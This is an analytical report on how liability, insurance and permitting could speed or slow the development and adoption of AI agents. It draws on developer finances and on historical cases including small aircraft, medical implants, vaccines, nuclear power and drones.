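The most obvious way limits on deployment could slow AI development is by reducing the money available for it. Experiments and training runs both need computing power, which developers pay for with revenue from customers and capital from investors who expect more customers later. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

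Investors can cover part of the difference for a while. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its November IPO, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), but that is less than a tenth of the commitments. Revenue must grow several times over to pay for the rest. If hospitals, banks and law firms could not use agents unsupervised, a developer in this position might have to buy less computing power, and its researchers would run fewer experiments.

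How much frictions would then delay a given AI capability depends on whether they take a fixed share of revenue or slow its growth. Suppose a developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on computing, and that revenue would otherwise triple every year. If frictions cost it a fifth of that revenue, it reaches each level of spending two to three months late. If they reduce growth from tripling to doubling, a ninefold increase takes more than three years instead of two, and the delay keeps growing. A commenter on Barnett's post similarly argued that even a 100% tax on AI chips would cause a delay of only months if effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, doubles more than once a year.

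Customers in regulated fields may not matter much yet. Software work is a large source of AI developers' revenue, and programmers need no licence. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, a rate that would multiply it by 81 in a year. He thought this could not last, chiefly because there was not enough computing power. A company with more demand than computing power loses little when an insurer deters a hospital from buying, because it can sell the same capacity to a software firm, perhaps at a slightly lower price.

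Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed to about 47% in the third quarter, from about 144% in the second. At that rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, and Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests that computing power was still scarce. But as AI developers' spending commitments grow, it becomes less likely that sales to programmers alone will cover them. If developers come to depend on medicine, finance and law for growth, liability and permits in those fields could slow research too, probably after a lag, because investors would first have to notice that sales were falling short.

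### Skills that need practice

Developers may also need customers in order to train their agents. They rely largely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Whether a change of medicine was wise, for example, may not be clear for months, and the evidence is in a hospital's records. A developer whose agents cannot act in hospitals will find it hard to train them on the results of such decisions, just as driverless cars had to learn on real roads.

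Supervised use supplies some of this experience. When a Doctronic physician approves or rejects a renewal, the company learns what a doctor thinks of its agent's judgement, even though the agent cannot yet act alone. But a doctor's approval does not show that the patient did well, and when a reviewer stops a mistake, no one sees what it would have led to.

This problem affects AI research less. Developers own the results of their experiments, and many of those results arrive within hours or days. Liability and permits will therefore probably have little effect on when AI can write software or improve other AI, as long as funding continues. They could delay by years when AI can run a hospital ward, because AI may have to learn part of that job by doing it, which requires permission.

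## The case that liability and insurance speed adoption

Some people in the insurance business expect liability and insurance to speed up the adoption of AI agents. Before a hospital lets an agent work on its wards, its lawyers will want to know who pays for the agent's mistakes. If the law is clear and an insurer will cover the losses, the hospital may agree years sooner than if it had to wait for the agent to prove itself elsewhere.

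Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2025 that where AI governance is suitably robust, "growth and adoption are stronger and faster". *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* (2025) describes a "virtuous cycle" in which insurers look for documented controls on a firm's AI, such as audit trails, and offer broader cover where the controls are strong. This gives firms a reason to improve their controls and customers a reason to trust them. Kalinich gave no figures to support this claim about growth and adoption, and Aon earns its money by arranging insurance.

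Kalinich admitted that insurers lacked the loss records to price some AI risks with confidence, and that agents make it harder to tell who is responsible for a mistake. He thought insurers could keep up if the law allocated liability clearly and they used risk models that adapt as AI changes. The law can allocate liability clearly and still limit it. One of his examples of good policy, the SAFETY Act of 2002, encouraged companies to develop anti-terrorism technology by protecting them from some lawsuits.

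### How insurance could win over buyers

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, has built its business on this cycle. It develops safety standards, audits and risk models for AI, and offers insurance. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that small AI vendors need insurance to win contracts from large companies, and need safeguards to get the insurance. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, and Trout works for it.

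An AI agent that handles refunds for a shop might issue unauthorized refunds or use the wrong payment tool. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation on AI in finance, uses a similar example. As safeguards, the vendor could restrict the agent to approved tools, limit the size and number of its transactions, and log each one. An independent tester could then try to make the agent break those limits. The tester's report would list what went wrong, what the vendor fixed and what risk remains, and the buyer would decide whether that risk is acceptable.

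Insurance could also help the shop choose between agents it cannot test. Suppose one vendor's agent makes one bad refund in 1,000, a rival's makes one in 100, and each bad refund costs $1,000. A promise to cover every loss would cost the careful vendor an average of $1 per refund and the careless one $10, so the careful vendor can make that promise at a price its rival cannot match. A vendor too small for the shop to rely on its promise can buy a policy instead. But an insurer that cannot tell the agents apart might charge both vendors $5.50 per refund. The careful vendor would then pay more than five times its expected claims, and the shop could not tell from the policies which agent is better.

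Large AI companies already use legal protection to sell their products. In 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe and others promised, within months of each other, to cover customers against copyright claims over their AI tools. Their speed suggests that they thought customers cared about this protection, though it doesn't show how many customers would otherwise have stayed away.

Surveys also suggest that some buyers are holding back. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), an AIUC report with co-authors from insurers, universities and AI developers, cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed AI projects because they feared errors and malfunctions. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers that CSIS describes, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it.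 However, some of the leaders who slowed down may want better agents, which insurance would not give them.

### What earlier insurers achieved

When electricity created new fire hazards, insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to study the risks, set standards and certify products. It still certifies household light bulbs. Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes model safety codes. These codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Most governments do, partly because insurers grade communities on how strictly they enforce the codes and set prices accordingly.

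Testing made electricity easier to trust, but the productivity gains took about another 25 years because factories first had to reorganise around it. If reorganisation is again the main limit on speed, even excellent insurance for agents might do little to speed up their deployment.

Workers' compensation provides clearer evidence on safety. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, credits this arrangement with much of a 50% fall in injury rates between 1926 and 1945. But the period begins more than a decade after the laws and includes the Depression and a world war, so insurers are unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The case suggests that insurers can make a technology safer, but it provides little evidence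 on whether they speed adoption, because factories were already using the dangerous machines.

### Liability as a reason to invent

*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found only two earlier empirical studies in economics and management that linked liability to innovation. In both, higher liability was associated with more innovation on average.

Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American firms in the 1980s and found that those that spent more on liability insurance also did more research for their size. They estimated that liability costs at the sample average raised research intensity by 15%, but that very high costs lowered it. A weakness of the comparison is that a company that launches many new products may do more research and also face more lawsuits, without either causing the other.

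Galasso and Luo (2017) studied American states that passed reforms reducing doctors' exposure to malpractice claims. Patenting of medical devices then fell significantly in those states, with the largest fall in the fields of medicine where doctors were most likely to face a claim. This fits their explanation that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that make injuries less likely. When doctors are less afraid of being sued, some of that demand disappears, and inventors have less reason to develop such devices.

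In *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2023) use the term *risk-mitigating technologies* for inventions that make harm less likely or less severe. They give the example of a way of constructing images in CT scanners that cut radiation doses by up to 80–90%. After accidents with older machines, hospitals and manufacturers worried about patients receiving too much radiation. Buying a new scanner protected a hospital's patients and reduced its risk of a lawsuit, so the hospital would pay more for the machine.

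An agent that catches dangerous drug combinations could appeal to a clinic for the same reason. But surgical robots show that a safer technology can also bring lawsuits. Surgeons and hospital managers report fewer complications with robots, yet Galasso and Luo counted 253 federal product liability cases involving Intuitive Surgical, a leading maker, between 2009 and 2022. With robots, as with agents, it is often hard to tell whether the user or the technology caused an injury, and because the technology is new, makers cannot point to decades-old safety standards in their defence.

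Neither of the two earlier studies measured how fast buyers adopted products, and both report averages. In a third case, covered in a later section, implant patents fell 36% relative to patents for other devices after lawsuits against the suppliers of materials for medical implants.

### When liability favours the agent

A clinic has a legal reason to switch to an agent if

*s*<sub>p</sub>*H*<sub>p</sub> > *s*<sub>a</sub>*H*<sub>a</sub>

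where *H*<sub>p</sub> is the total harm from people's errors, *H*<sub>a</sub> is the total harm from the agent's errors on the same tasks, and *s*<sub>p</sub> and *s*<sub>a</sub> are the shares of each that the clinic pays for. In the earlier example, people's errors did $1,000,000 of harm per 100,000 tasks and the agent's did $200,000.

| Share paid for people's errors | Share paid for the agent's errors | Liability with people | Liability with the agent | Effect of switching |
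|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $100,000 | $20,000 | Saves $80,000 |
| 30% | 30% | $300,000 | $60,000 | Saves $240,000 |
| 30% | 60% | $300,000 | $120,000 | Saves $180,000 |
| 10% | 60% | $100,000 | $120,000 | Costs $20,000 |

Stricter liability therefore speeds up the adoption of a safer agent if it also applies to people's mistakes. Tripling both shares from 10% to 30% triples the legal saving, from 80 cents to $2.40 per task. If only the agent's share rises, stricter liability can discourage firms from switching to the agent, even though it is safer.

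The harm each error does matters as well as the number of errors. If each of the agent's 20 errors did $60,000 of harm instead of $10,000, the total would be $1.2 million, and the clinic would pay more with the agent than without it, even if the law treated both cases alike. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe because agents are gaining abilities faster than they are becoming reliable. They contrast a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A buyer could reasonably welcome liability for an agent that renews routine prescriptions but fear it for one that chooses treatments.

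### What happened with cyber insurance

The cycle also depends on insurers charging less for safer agents, and their record with computer security is discouraging. Cyber policies cover losses such as data breaches. Insurers sold the first ones in the late 1990s, with narrow terms and very low limits. In 2002 California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. People who learned that a company had lost their data could now sue it, and insurers began to cover the legal costs. By 2015 those costs averaged $1.07 million for a breached company, compared with $170,000 for notifying the people affected.

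Over the same years, insurers excluded digital losses from standard business policies, which left room for a separate product. Large breaches at Target, Sony Pictures, Anthem and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers claims data to price it. The market took roughly 20 years to mature. According to Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, it is now worth $16.5 billion in the United States.

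In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to help cyber insurance grow, because it believed insurers would reward good security with lower premiums, much as fire insurers reward sprinklers. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that this didn't happen. They found that most insurers relied on questionnaires and set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A firm might truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication but have forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. Better security barely changed the premium, so premiums gave firms little reason to improve their security.

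Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that insurers kept using questionnaires instead of more thorough inspections partly because they feared annoying clients who could go elsewhere. Insurers also often failed to learn from their own claims, because the lawyers they supplied sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had been missing. Ransomware claims surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

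The history of cyber insurance weakens the claim that insurance makes a technology safer more than it weakens the claim that insurance speeds adoption. Cyber insurers did pay claims, and a business that mainly fears a ruinous bill may buy an AI agent once it has coverage, even if its insurer never inspects anything. But companies moved much of their business online during the two decades when cyber insurance was still immature, so most evidently did not wait for it.

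Insurance without inspection may make agents more dangerous, because a firm that no longer bears its losses has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can more than offset it. He sees the most potential for this in rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, and much less in small risks and in products that injure their own buyers, since customers already punish bad products. His conclusion fits poorly with AIUC's sales argument, which is mostly about ordinary business customers.

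### Can insurers inspect an agent?

In his 2026 reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, Trout points out that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on a few controls to require. He also thinks AI is easier to inspect than earlier technologies, because testers can cheaply attack a working AI system to see how it fails, whereas nobody would do this to a nuclear power station. Before selling a policy, an insurer could give an AI agent that handles refunds 10,000 difficult requests to learn how often it fails, instead of waiting for 20 years of claims.

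AI insurers have better tools than early cyber insurers had, at least for agents with narrow jobs. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing cover from records of what agents do. It finds that if insurers charge every user of a product the same rate, customers with low-risk uses such as document processing subsidise those with financial uses by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and then drop their cover. But the method needs fixed tasks and permissions, so it does not work for agents that explore freely or set their own goals, which are the agents that would replace the most labour.

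A test result can also go out of date quickly. AIUC advises reassessing the affected parts when a vendor changes an agent's model, instructions, tools or permissions, so a vendor that updates its agent every month would need almost continuous testing. AIUC also warns that testing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment is safe.

Few insurers seem to look that closely yet. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, which found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI and often could not tell whether a customer used it. Insurers that test thoroughly will also face the pressure that kept cyber insurers relying on questionnaires, since a vendor with a mediocre agent will prefer an insurer that checks less.

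## Did lawsuits and lost insurance stall earlier technologies?

Businesses moved online without waiting for cyber insurance to mature. But companies in four industries (small aircraft, medical implants, childhood vaccines and nuclear reactors) stopped supplying some products, or threatened to, because they feared lawsuits or could not buy insurance. The US Congress changed the law in all four cases.

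### Small aircraft

American manufacturers shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, traces the legal causes of this decline to 1963, when California's highest court let people win product liability cases without proving carelessness. Other states followed, and lawsuits after crashes multiplied. Families could sue a manufacturer over any plane it had built, however old. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986.

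Manufacturers spent much of that money on cases they won. *Tort Reform & GARA* (Rodriguez, 2005) describes a study by the manufacturer Beech of 203 crashes over four years. Federal investigators had blamed none of them on design or manufacture, yet Beech spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. Insurers became less willing to cover manufacturers, and one underwriter at Lloyd's of London was willing to insure aviation but not "the risks of the American legal system". By 1987 Piper, another leading manufacturer, was paying all its own claims, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1991. In 1986 Cessna, the largest manufacturer, stopped making piston-engine planes, the propeller aircraft that most private pilots fly.

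The order of events doesn't quite fit this account. According to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), a trade magazine's interviews with people who campaigned to change the law, shipments had already fallen to about 2,500 by the mid-1980s. So roughly nine-tenths of the fall came before Cessna closed its piston lines. Falling sales also raised the legal cost of each new plane, because claims came from the whole existing fleet and their cost was spread over fewer new planes. Spread over 2,500 planes, $210 million is $84,000 each, close to the $70,000 to $100,000 that manufacturers reported in 1987. Spread over 18,000 planes, it would have been less than $12,000 each. Liability probably deepened a slump that had also begun for other reasons, since higher prices drove away buyers and the lost sales pushed prices up further.

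Small-plane sales also fell for many other reasons. The American economy went through recessions in 1980, 1981–82 and 1990–91. Fuel and maintenance became more expensive, and Congress repealed a tax credit that had helped businesses buy aircraft. A small plane can last 30 years or more, so new planes, which offered few improvements, had to compete with the thousands sold each year in the 1970s. The experts GAO consulted thought the price of new aircraft mattered most. The average price of a single-engine plane more than doubled between 1975 and 1990, even after adjusting for inflation, and liability accounts for part of that increase. Some people still wanted new planes. From 1989 to 1992, Americans registered more single-engine planes built from kits than planes built in factories.

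Congress tried to revive the industry with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994. The law bars most lawsuits against the maker of a plane with fewer than 20 seats once the plane is 18 years old. Each new part has its own 18-year period, and a manufacturer that misled regulators about a defect can lose the protection. Cessna had promised to resume production if the law passed, and it opened a new factory in 1996. Piper emerged from bankruptcy. One manufacturer had about 80 open lawsuits by 2001, down from around 900 in the early 1980s.

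Annual shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000, but the law was not the only cause. It took effect in the industry's worst year, when a long economic boom was under way and companies had begun buying shares in business jets. Prices kept rising, partly because new planes had better equipment. Even if the Act caused the whole recovery, by 2000 it had restored only about a ninth of the annual sales lost since 1978. AOPA's *Aircraft market steady in 2025* puts deliveries last year at 3,230, less than a fifth of the 1978 figure. Liability may have done more harm than the weak recovery suggests. The number of student pilots had fallen by more than a third by 1994, and people who never learned to fly would not start buying planes just because the law had changed.

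*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) found that accidents became less likely once a plane passed the Act's 18-year age limit, after which its owner could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay for a crash. Trial lawyers had warned that the Act would make flying more dangerous. A plane's design does not change when it turns 18, so any sudden change in accidents at that age probably comes from owners and pilots. A rough first estimate put the fall at 38% relative to younger planes. Some of the fall came from less flying, especially at night, but people also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. If AI developers had to pay for every mistake their agents made, the firms using those agents might likewise supervise them less.

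### Medical implants

Fear of lawsuits also kept suppliers out of the small-aircraft market. Unison Industries had a better ignition system but did not offer it for small planes before 1994, because lawyers could have cited the improvement as evidence against its older systems. Unison could wait because it had a thriving business in commercial jets and military aircraft. If a supplier like that withdraws a product its customers cannot replace, it can delay a whole industry.

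Lawsuits stalled medical implants in the 1990s. A company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. Regulators approved it in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but within several years the implants began to break up inside patients. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer, about five cents' worth per implant. DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from the product. It won every case that went to trial, but the 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost it more than $40 million.

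Suppliers of silicone for breast implants ran into similar trouble. DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and in one survey about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers. Citron (1994), in *Medical Devices, Component Materials, and Product Liability*, writes that a leading maker of synthetic fibre began to discourage its use in permanent implants even though surgeons had sewn heart valves into place through a ring of the fabric for more than 20 years, with no known harm from the fibre. Some makers of computer chips also refused to supply implants. Citron, an executive at the device company Medtronic, had an interest in legal protection for suppliers. He explains that a contract could not easily replace such protection, because even if an implant maker promised to pay any damages, the supplier would still face the disruption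 and bad publicity of a lawsuit, and a promise from a start-up was worth little.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show why a supplier might leave instead of raising its price. Suppose 100 implant makers each want one batch of a material that costs almost nothing to produce. The most each would pay varies evenly from $0 to $100. If each sale brings an expected legal cost of *l* dollars, the supplier's profit at price *p* is

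(*p* − *l*)(100 − *p*)

which is highest when *p* = (100 + *l*)/2. With no legal cost, the supplier charges $50, sells 50 batches and makes $2,500. With a legal cost of $40, it charges $70, sells 30 batches and makes $900. Once the legal cost exceeds $100, no price is high enough, so the supplier leaves. Leaving is cheap for a company with other customers. For every $1 billion that suppliers earned from polymers elsewhere, implants brought in about $50,000.

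Galasso and Luo then measured the effect on invention. They compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, using more than 46,000 patents from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the scandals could have discouraged inventors. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. Afterwards, implant patenting was 36% lower than if the earlier gap between the groups had stayed the same, and the shortfall grew as more suppliers left. Applications to sell new high-risk implants also fell, by about half in one estimate.

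The number of implant operations did not fall relative to other operations, so patients' fear does not seem to explain the drop in patenting. American firms also patented less relative to foreign firms, which faced the same American courts when they sold in the United States but could buy materials more easily abroad. The six largest device firms were less affected than the rest, perhaps because they could offer suppliers better insurance. Polymer patents did not fall, even at DuPont, which is what the model predicts for a supplier with many other customers.

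Suppliers of raw materials had always had a good legal defence, and it had worked for DuPont in court, but they wanted to avoid the cost of using it. The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 therefore lets suppliers leave a lawsuit early if they had no part in designing or making the implant and the material itself was not defective. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won all of them.

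Implant patenting returned to its old position relative to other devices four to five years after the Act, some 12 years after Vitek's bankruptcy. Galasso and Luo call this only suggestive evidence that the Act caused the recovery, since implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers stronger guarantees. Patenting never rose above its old relative level to make up for the lost years, so the missing inventions seem to have been lost rather than postponed. Surgeons kept using the implants they already had, so liability slowed the arrival of new products much more than the use of existing ones.

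### Could AI developers withdraw too?

Like DuPont, an AI developer sells a general-purpose product to thousands of firms, many of them small. If a start-up's medical agent injures patients and the start-up goes bankrupt, the patients' lawyers will look for a defendant with money. Galasso and Luo name AI as a natural setting for this problem. Developers' contracts limit what they owe their customers, but those terms do not bind a patient who never agreed to them. DuPont was sued even though it had warned implant makers that its materials were not made for medical use. A developer that expected lawsuits to cost more than medical agents could earn might forbid medical use and keep selling to programmers.

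But AI developers have more to lose by leaving a market than DuPont did. Implants were a negligible market for DuPont, while medicine, finance and law could become large markets for AI developers, which have enormous computing bills. Their customers may also find it easier to switch suppliers. An implant maker had to find and test another material that could survive for years inside the body, whereas a firm can often move its agent to another developer's model or to one it can download and run itself. The firm would still have to retest the agent and may need a new permit.

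The 1998 remedy, an exemption for uninvolved suppliers, would be harder to apply to AI agents. A polymer supplier can plausibly say it had no part in designing a jaw joint. A developer that trains a model to plan and take actions has shaped much of the agent's behaviour, so a similar exemption might not protect it.

Lawsuits against a product's maker seem to do less widespread damage than lawsuits against its supplier. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced a total of 37 mass litigations, which comprised 215,483 individual cases. While a litigation was active, typically for about seven years, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the category at issue. Rivals in that category also slowed down, but by less.

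Galasso and Luo found no slowdown in other categories, even closely related ones, and the number of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended. Patenting held steady throughout. Later devices caused fewer and less severe injuries, which fits the earlier evidence that liability can encourage safer designs. Still, seven years is longer than the time since ChatGPT's release, so an AI company that slowed down for that long in one field could miss several generations of models.

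Permits can reduce the risk of lawsuits. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that federal approval through the strictest review for medical devices blocks most product liability suits under state law. Lawsuits over those devices fell, and the slowdown that came with them disappeared. A developer might accept a long approval process for a medical agent if approval offered similar protection, though an injured patient would then have less chance of compensation.

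### Vaccines and nuclear power

Congress gave vaccine makers a different kind of protection. In the early 1980s, parents began suing the makers of the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) vaccine over seizures and brain damage. There was one such lawsuit in 1979 and 219 in 1985. By the end of 1984, two of the three main suppliers had stopped selling the vaccine in the United States, one of them because it had trouble getting insurance. The Centers for Disease Control advised doctors to postpone booster doses so that babies could have their first ones. The shortage eased in 1985, but the price kept rising. In 1986, the vaccine maker Lederle charged $11.40 a dose and set aside $8 of that for liability.

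Later research largely cleared the vaccine of causing lasting brain damage. Vaccine makers, like DuPont with its polymer, left the market because of the cost of lawsuits, whether or not their products had caused harm.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 set up a compensation fund, which began taking claims in 1988. The fund is paid for by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease the vaccine prevents. Before suing, a family must bring its claim to the fund, where it doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after vaccination, the family usually doesn't have to prove that the vaccine caused it either. The fund pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering. A family can refuse the award and sue, but the law limits the claims it can bring against the manufacturer.

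The fund replaced an unpredictable legal bill with a small, known charge on each dose. It may also have encouraged research. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which found that three changes in vaccine policy, including the compensation fund, were associated with 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines. The other two changes directly increased demand for vaccines, so the combined result is weak evidence of the fund's own effect.

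A fund of this kind suits injuries that are individually small and fairly regular, but a nuclear accident may never happen, or may cost billions of dollars in a day. In 1957 private insurers together offered $60 million of liability cover per reactor, while a government study estimated that the worst accident would cause $7 billion in property damage. Companies that wanted to build reactors told Congress they would not go ahead on those terms.

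The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy all the private insurance they could get. The government added a *backstop*, a promise to pay up to $500 million in losses beyond what private insurers would carry. The Act capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, the sum of the two layers. The cover also applied to anyone else who might be liable, including parts suppliers, so they had no need to leave as DuPont later did.

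In 1975 Congress began to replace government funding for nuclear accident claims with the industry's own money. Each reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large U.S. reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. They pay only after an accident, so they don't have to set aside billions of dollars in advance. AI developers could agree to share large losses in the same way, but this would work badly if a single fault bankrupted several of them at once.

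It is hard to know how much the Act achieved. Congress passed it before a commercial nuclear industry existed, so there is no earlier period to compare. Companies asking for protection also had good reason to exaggerate their reluctance to build without it. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million for the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, well within the private cover. American utilities ordered no new reactors for nearly three decades after 1978, although the Act remained in force. It had removed liability as the main obstacle, but high construction costs, weak growth in electricity demand and stricter safety rules were enough to stop them.

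The industry also wouldn't have to pay for accident damage above the cap, so victims would depend on Congress to vote them more money. Both the cap and the original backstop therefore made nuclear power look cheaper than it was.

### How often do technologies stall?

| Case | What slowed or stopped | Likely cause | Remedy | Evidence that liability was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Sales fell 95% in 16 years and never fully recovered | Liability, recessions, costs and used planes | 18-year limit on lawsuits (1994) | Moderate for part of the fall, weak for the whole |
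| Medical implants | Patenting fell by about a third, with recovery after some 12 years | Suppliers left after lawsuits against DuPont | Exemption for suppliers (1998) | Strong for the fall, suggestive for the remedy |
| Devices in mass litigation | New products fell about 40% for some seven years | Lawsuits against manufacturers | Litigation ended | Fairly strong |
| DTP vaccine | Shortage for about a year, then high prices | Lawsuits and scarce insurance | Compensation fund (1986) | Strong for the shortage, weaker for the fund's effect |
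| Nuclear power | Companies threatened not to build | Too little insurance for the worst accident | Pooled insurance, backstop and cap (1957) | Weak, with no comparison |

These cases are a poor guide to how often liability stalls a technology, because they are famous for having stalled or nearly stalled. If lawsuits had seriously delayed five technologies out of 100, a historian who studied only those five would find a delay every time. Galasso and Luo's sample of 45 device companies is less vulnerable to this problem, because they did not choose companies because their products had stalled, and it shows a much more limited effect.

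Many technologies have spread despite heavy litigation. Railways expanded across the United States in the nineteenth century while injured passengers and workers sued them. Surgical robots spread through hospitals despite hundreds of lawsuits against their leading maker. In 1916 New York's highest court ruled that a driver could sue Buick over a defective wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer, and courts elsewhere gradually followed. The number of cars in the United States still rose from about 3 million in 1916 to 23 million in 1929. Drivers did not wait for insurance either. Americans already owned some 20 million cars in 1927, when Massachusetts became the first state to require drivers to carry it.

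Lawsuits may slow AI agents more than they slowed cars, however. Crash victims could usually sue another driver instead of the manufacturer, but people harmed by an agent may have no such person to sue.

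## Did permits hold back drones, driverless cars and medical devices?

Drone operators, robotaxi companies and makers of medical devices usually need official permission before they can operate or sell, unlike carmakers in the 1910s, who could sell a new model without it. Three dates for each technology give a rough idea of how much this requirement delayed it: when it worked, when American governments allowed it, and when many people used it.

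| Technology | Worked | Allowed in the United States | Widely used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones for filming and surveying | 2013 | Case by case from 2014, under a general rule from 2016 | About 2018 |
| Long-distance delivery drones | 2016, in Rwanda | Company by company from 2019, with no general rule by 3 December 2026 | Not yet |
| Driverless taxis | 2020, in Phoenix | 2015 in Arizona, in stages from 2018 to 2023 in California | In a few cities, from about 2024 |
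| Automatic diabetic-eye screening | 2017, in a clinical trial | 2018 | Not by 2023 |

Here, a technology counts as working once customers could use it for the real job or it had done well in a realistic trial. Permits can explain the wait between that date and approval, but they can explain slow adoption after approval only if the approval came with tight conditions. Arizona allowed driverless cars five years before they worked by this definition.

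### Drones

Until 2014 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred almost all commercial drone flights in the United States. Congress had told the agency in 2012 to bring drones into the national airspace, and the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations* describes its approach since then as phased and incremental. In September 2014 the agency exempted six film companies from rules written for ordinary aircraft. Every later applicant needed its own exemption and a licensed pilot to fly the drone. The FAA had granted more than 5,000 exemptions by August 2016, when a general rule for small drones took effect.

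That rule let anyone who passed a written test fly a drone under 55 pounds for business, by day and within sight. More than 100,000 people qualified within two years. Ready-to-fly camera drones had been on sale since 2013, so the need for permission probably set the pace of adoption, and it delayed lawful use by up to three years. Actual use was delayed less, because some photographers and estate agents had flown without permission.

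Drone delivery companies have waited much longer for permission. A delivery service is of little use if the operator has to keep the drone in sight, but a company that wanted to fly farther had to apply for a waiver. To carry other people's goods for money over such distances, it also needed a certificate like those small airlines hold. Wing, a sister company of Google, got the first one for drones in April 2019.

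In December 2013 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said on television that drones might be delivering packages in four or five years. Amazon began regular drone deliveries to American customers in December 2022, about four years late. The FAA's rules were partly responsible, and Amazon did some of its early testing abroad because of them. But Amazon made its first delivery to a customer in England in 2016 and did not turn that trial into a regular service. Its test drones crashed repeatedly in 2021. In January 2025 it suspended its American deliveries after two crashes in the rain at a test site, although it had permission to make them.

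Zipline, a Californian company, began flying blood to Rwandan hospitals much earlier, in October 2016. Its small uncrewed planes dropped packages by parachute many miles from the operator. The FAA did not give Zipline an airline-type certificate until June 2022, though the company had made some deliveries in North Carolina under an emergency waiver from 2020. Permits may have delayed Zipline by four to six years in the United States.

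That is probably an overestimate, because Rwanda was also a better market. Hilly roads made deliveries by land slow, the skies were fairly empty, and the government that gave permission was also the customer. An American hospital with its own blood bank and a nearby motorway would have paid much less for the same flight. Australia also approved Wing's suburban drone deliveries in 2019, but drones still carry only a tiny share of its parcels.

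The United States still has no general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. A 2024 law gave the FAA four months to propose one and 16 months after that to finish it (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The agency published its proposal on 7 August 2025, nearly a year late. A White House office has been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026. The rule is due by 7 December but had not appeared by 3 December.

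Some of this delay comes from a safety problem. A drone has no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft, and some light aircraft do not broadcast their position. Under the proposal, those aircraft would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, but not when landing or taking off at an airport, or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened this question for public comment in January 2026. Ryan notes that congressional auditors later found gaps in the agency's plans for avoiding collisions.

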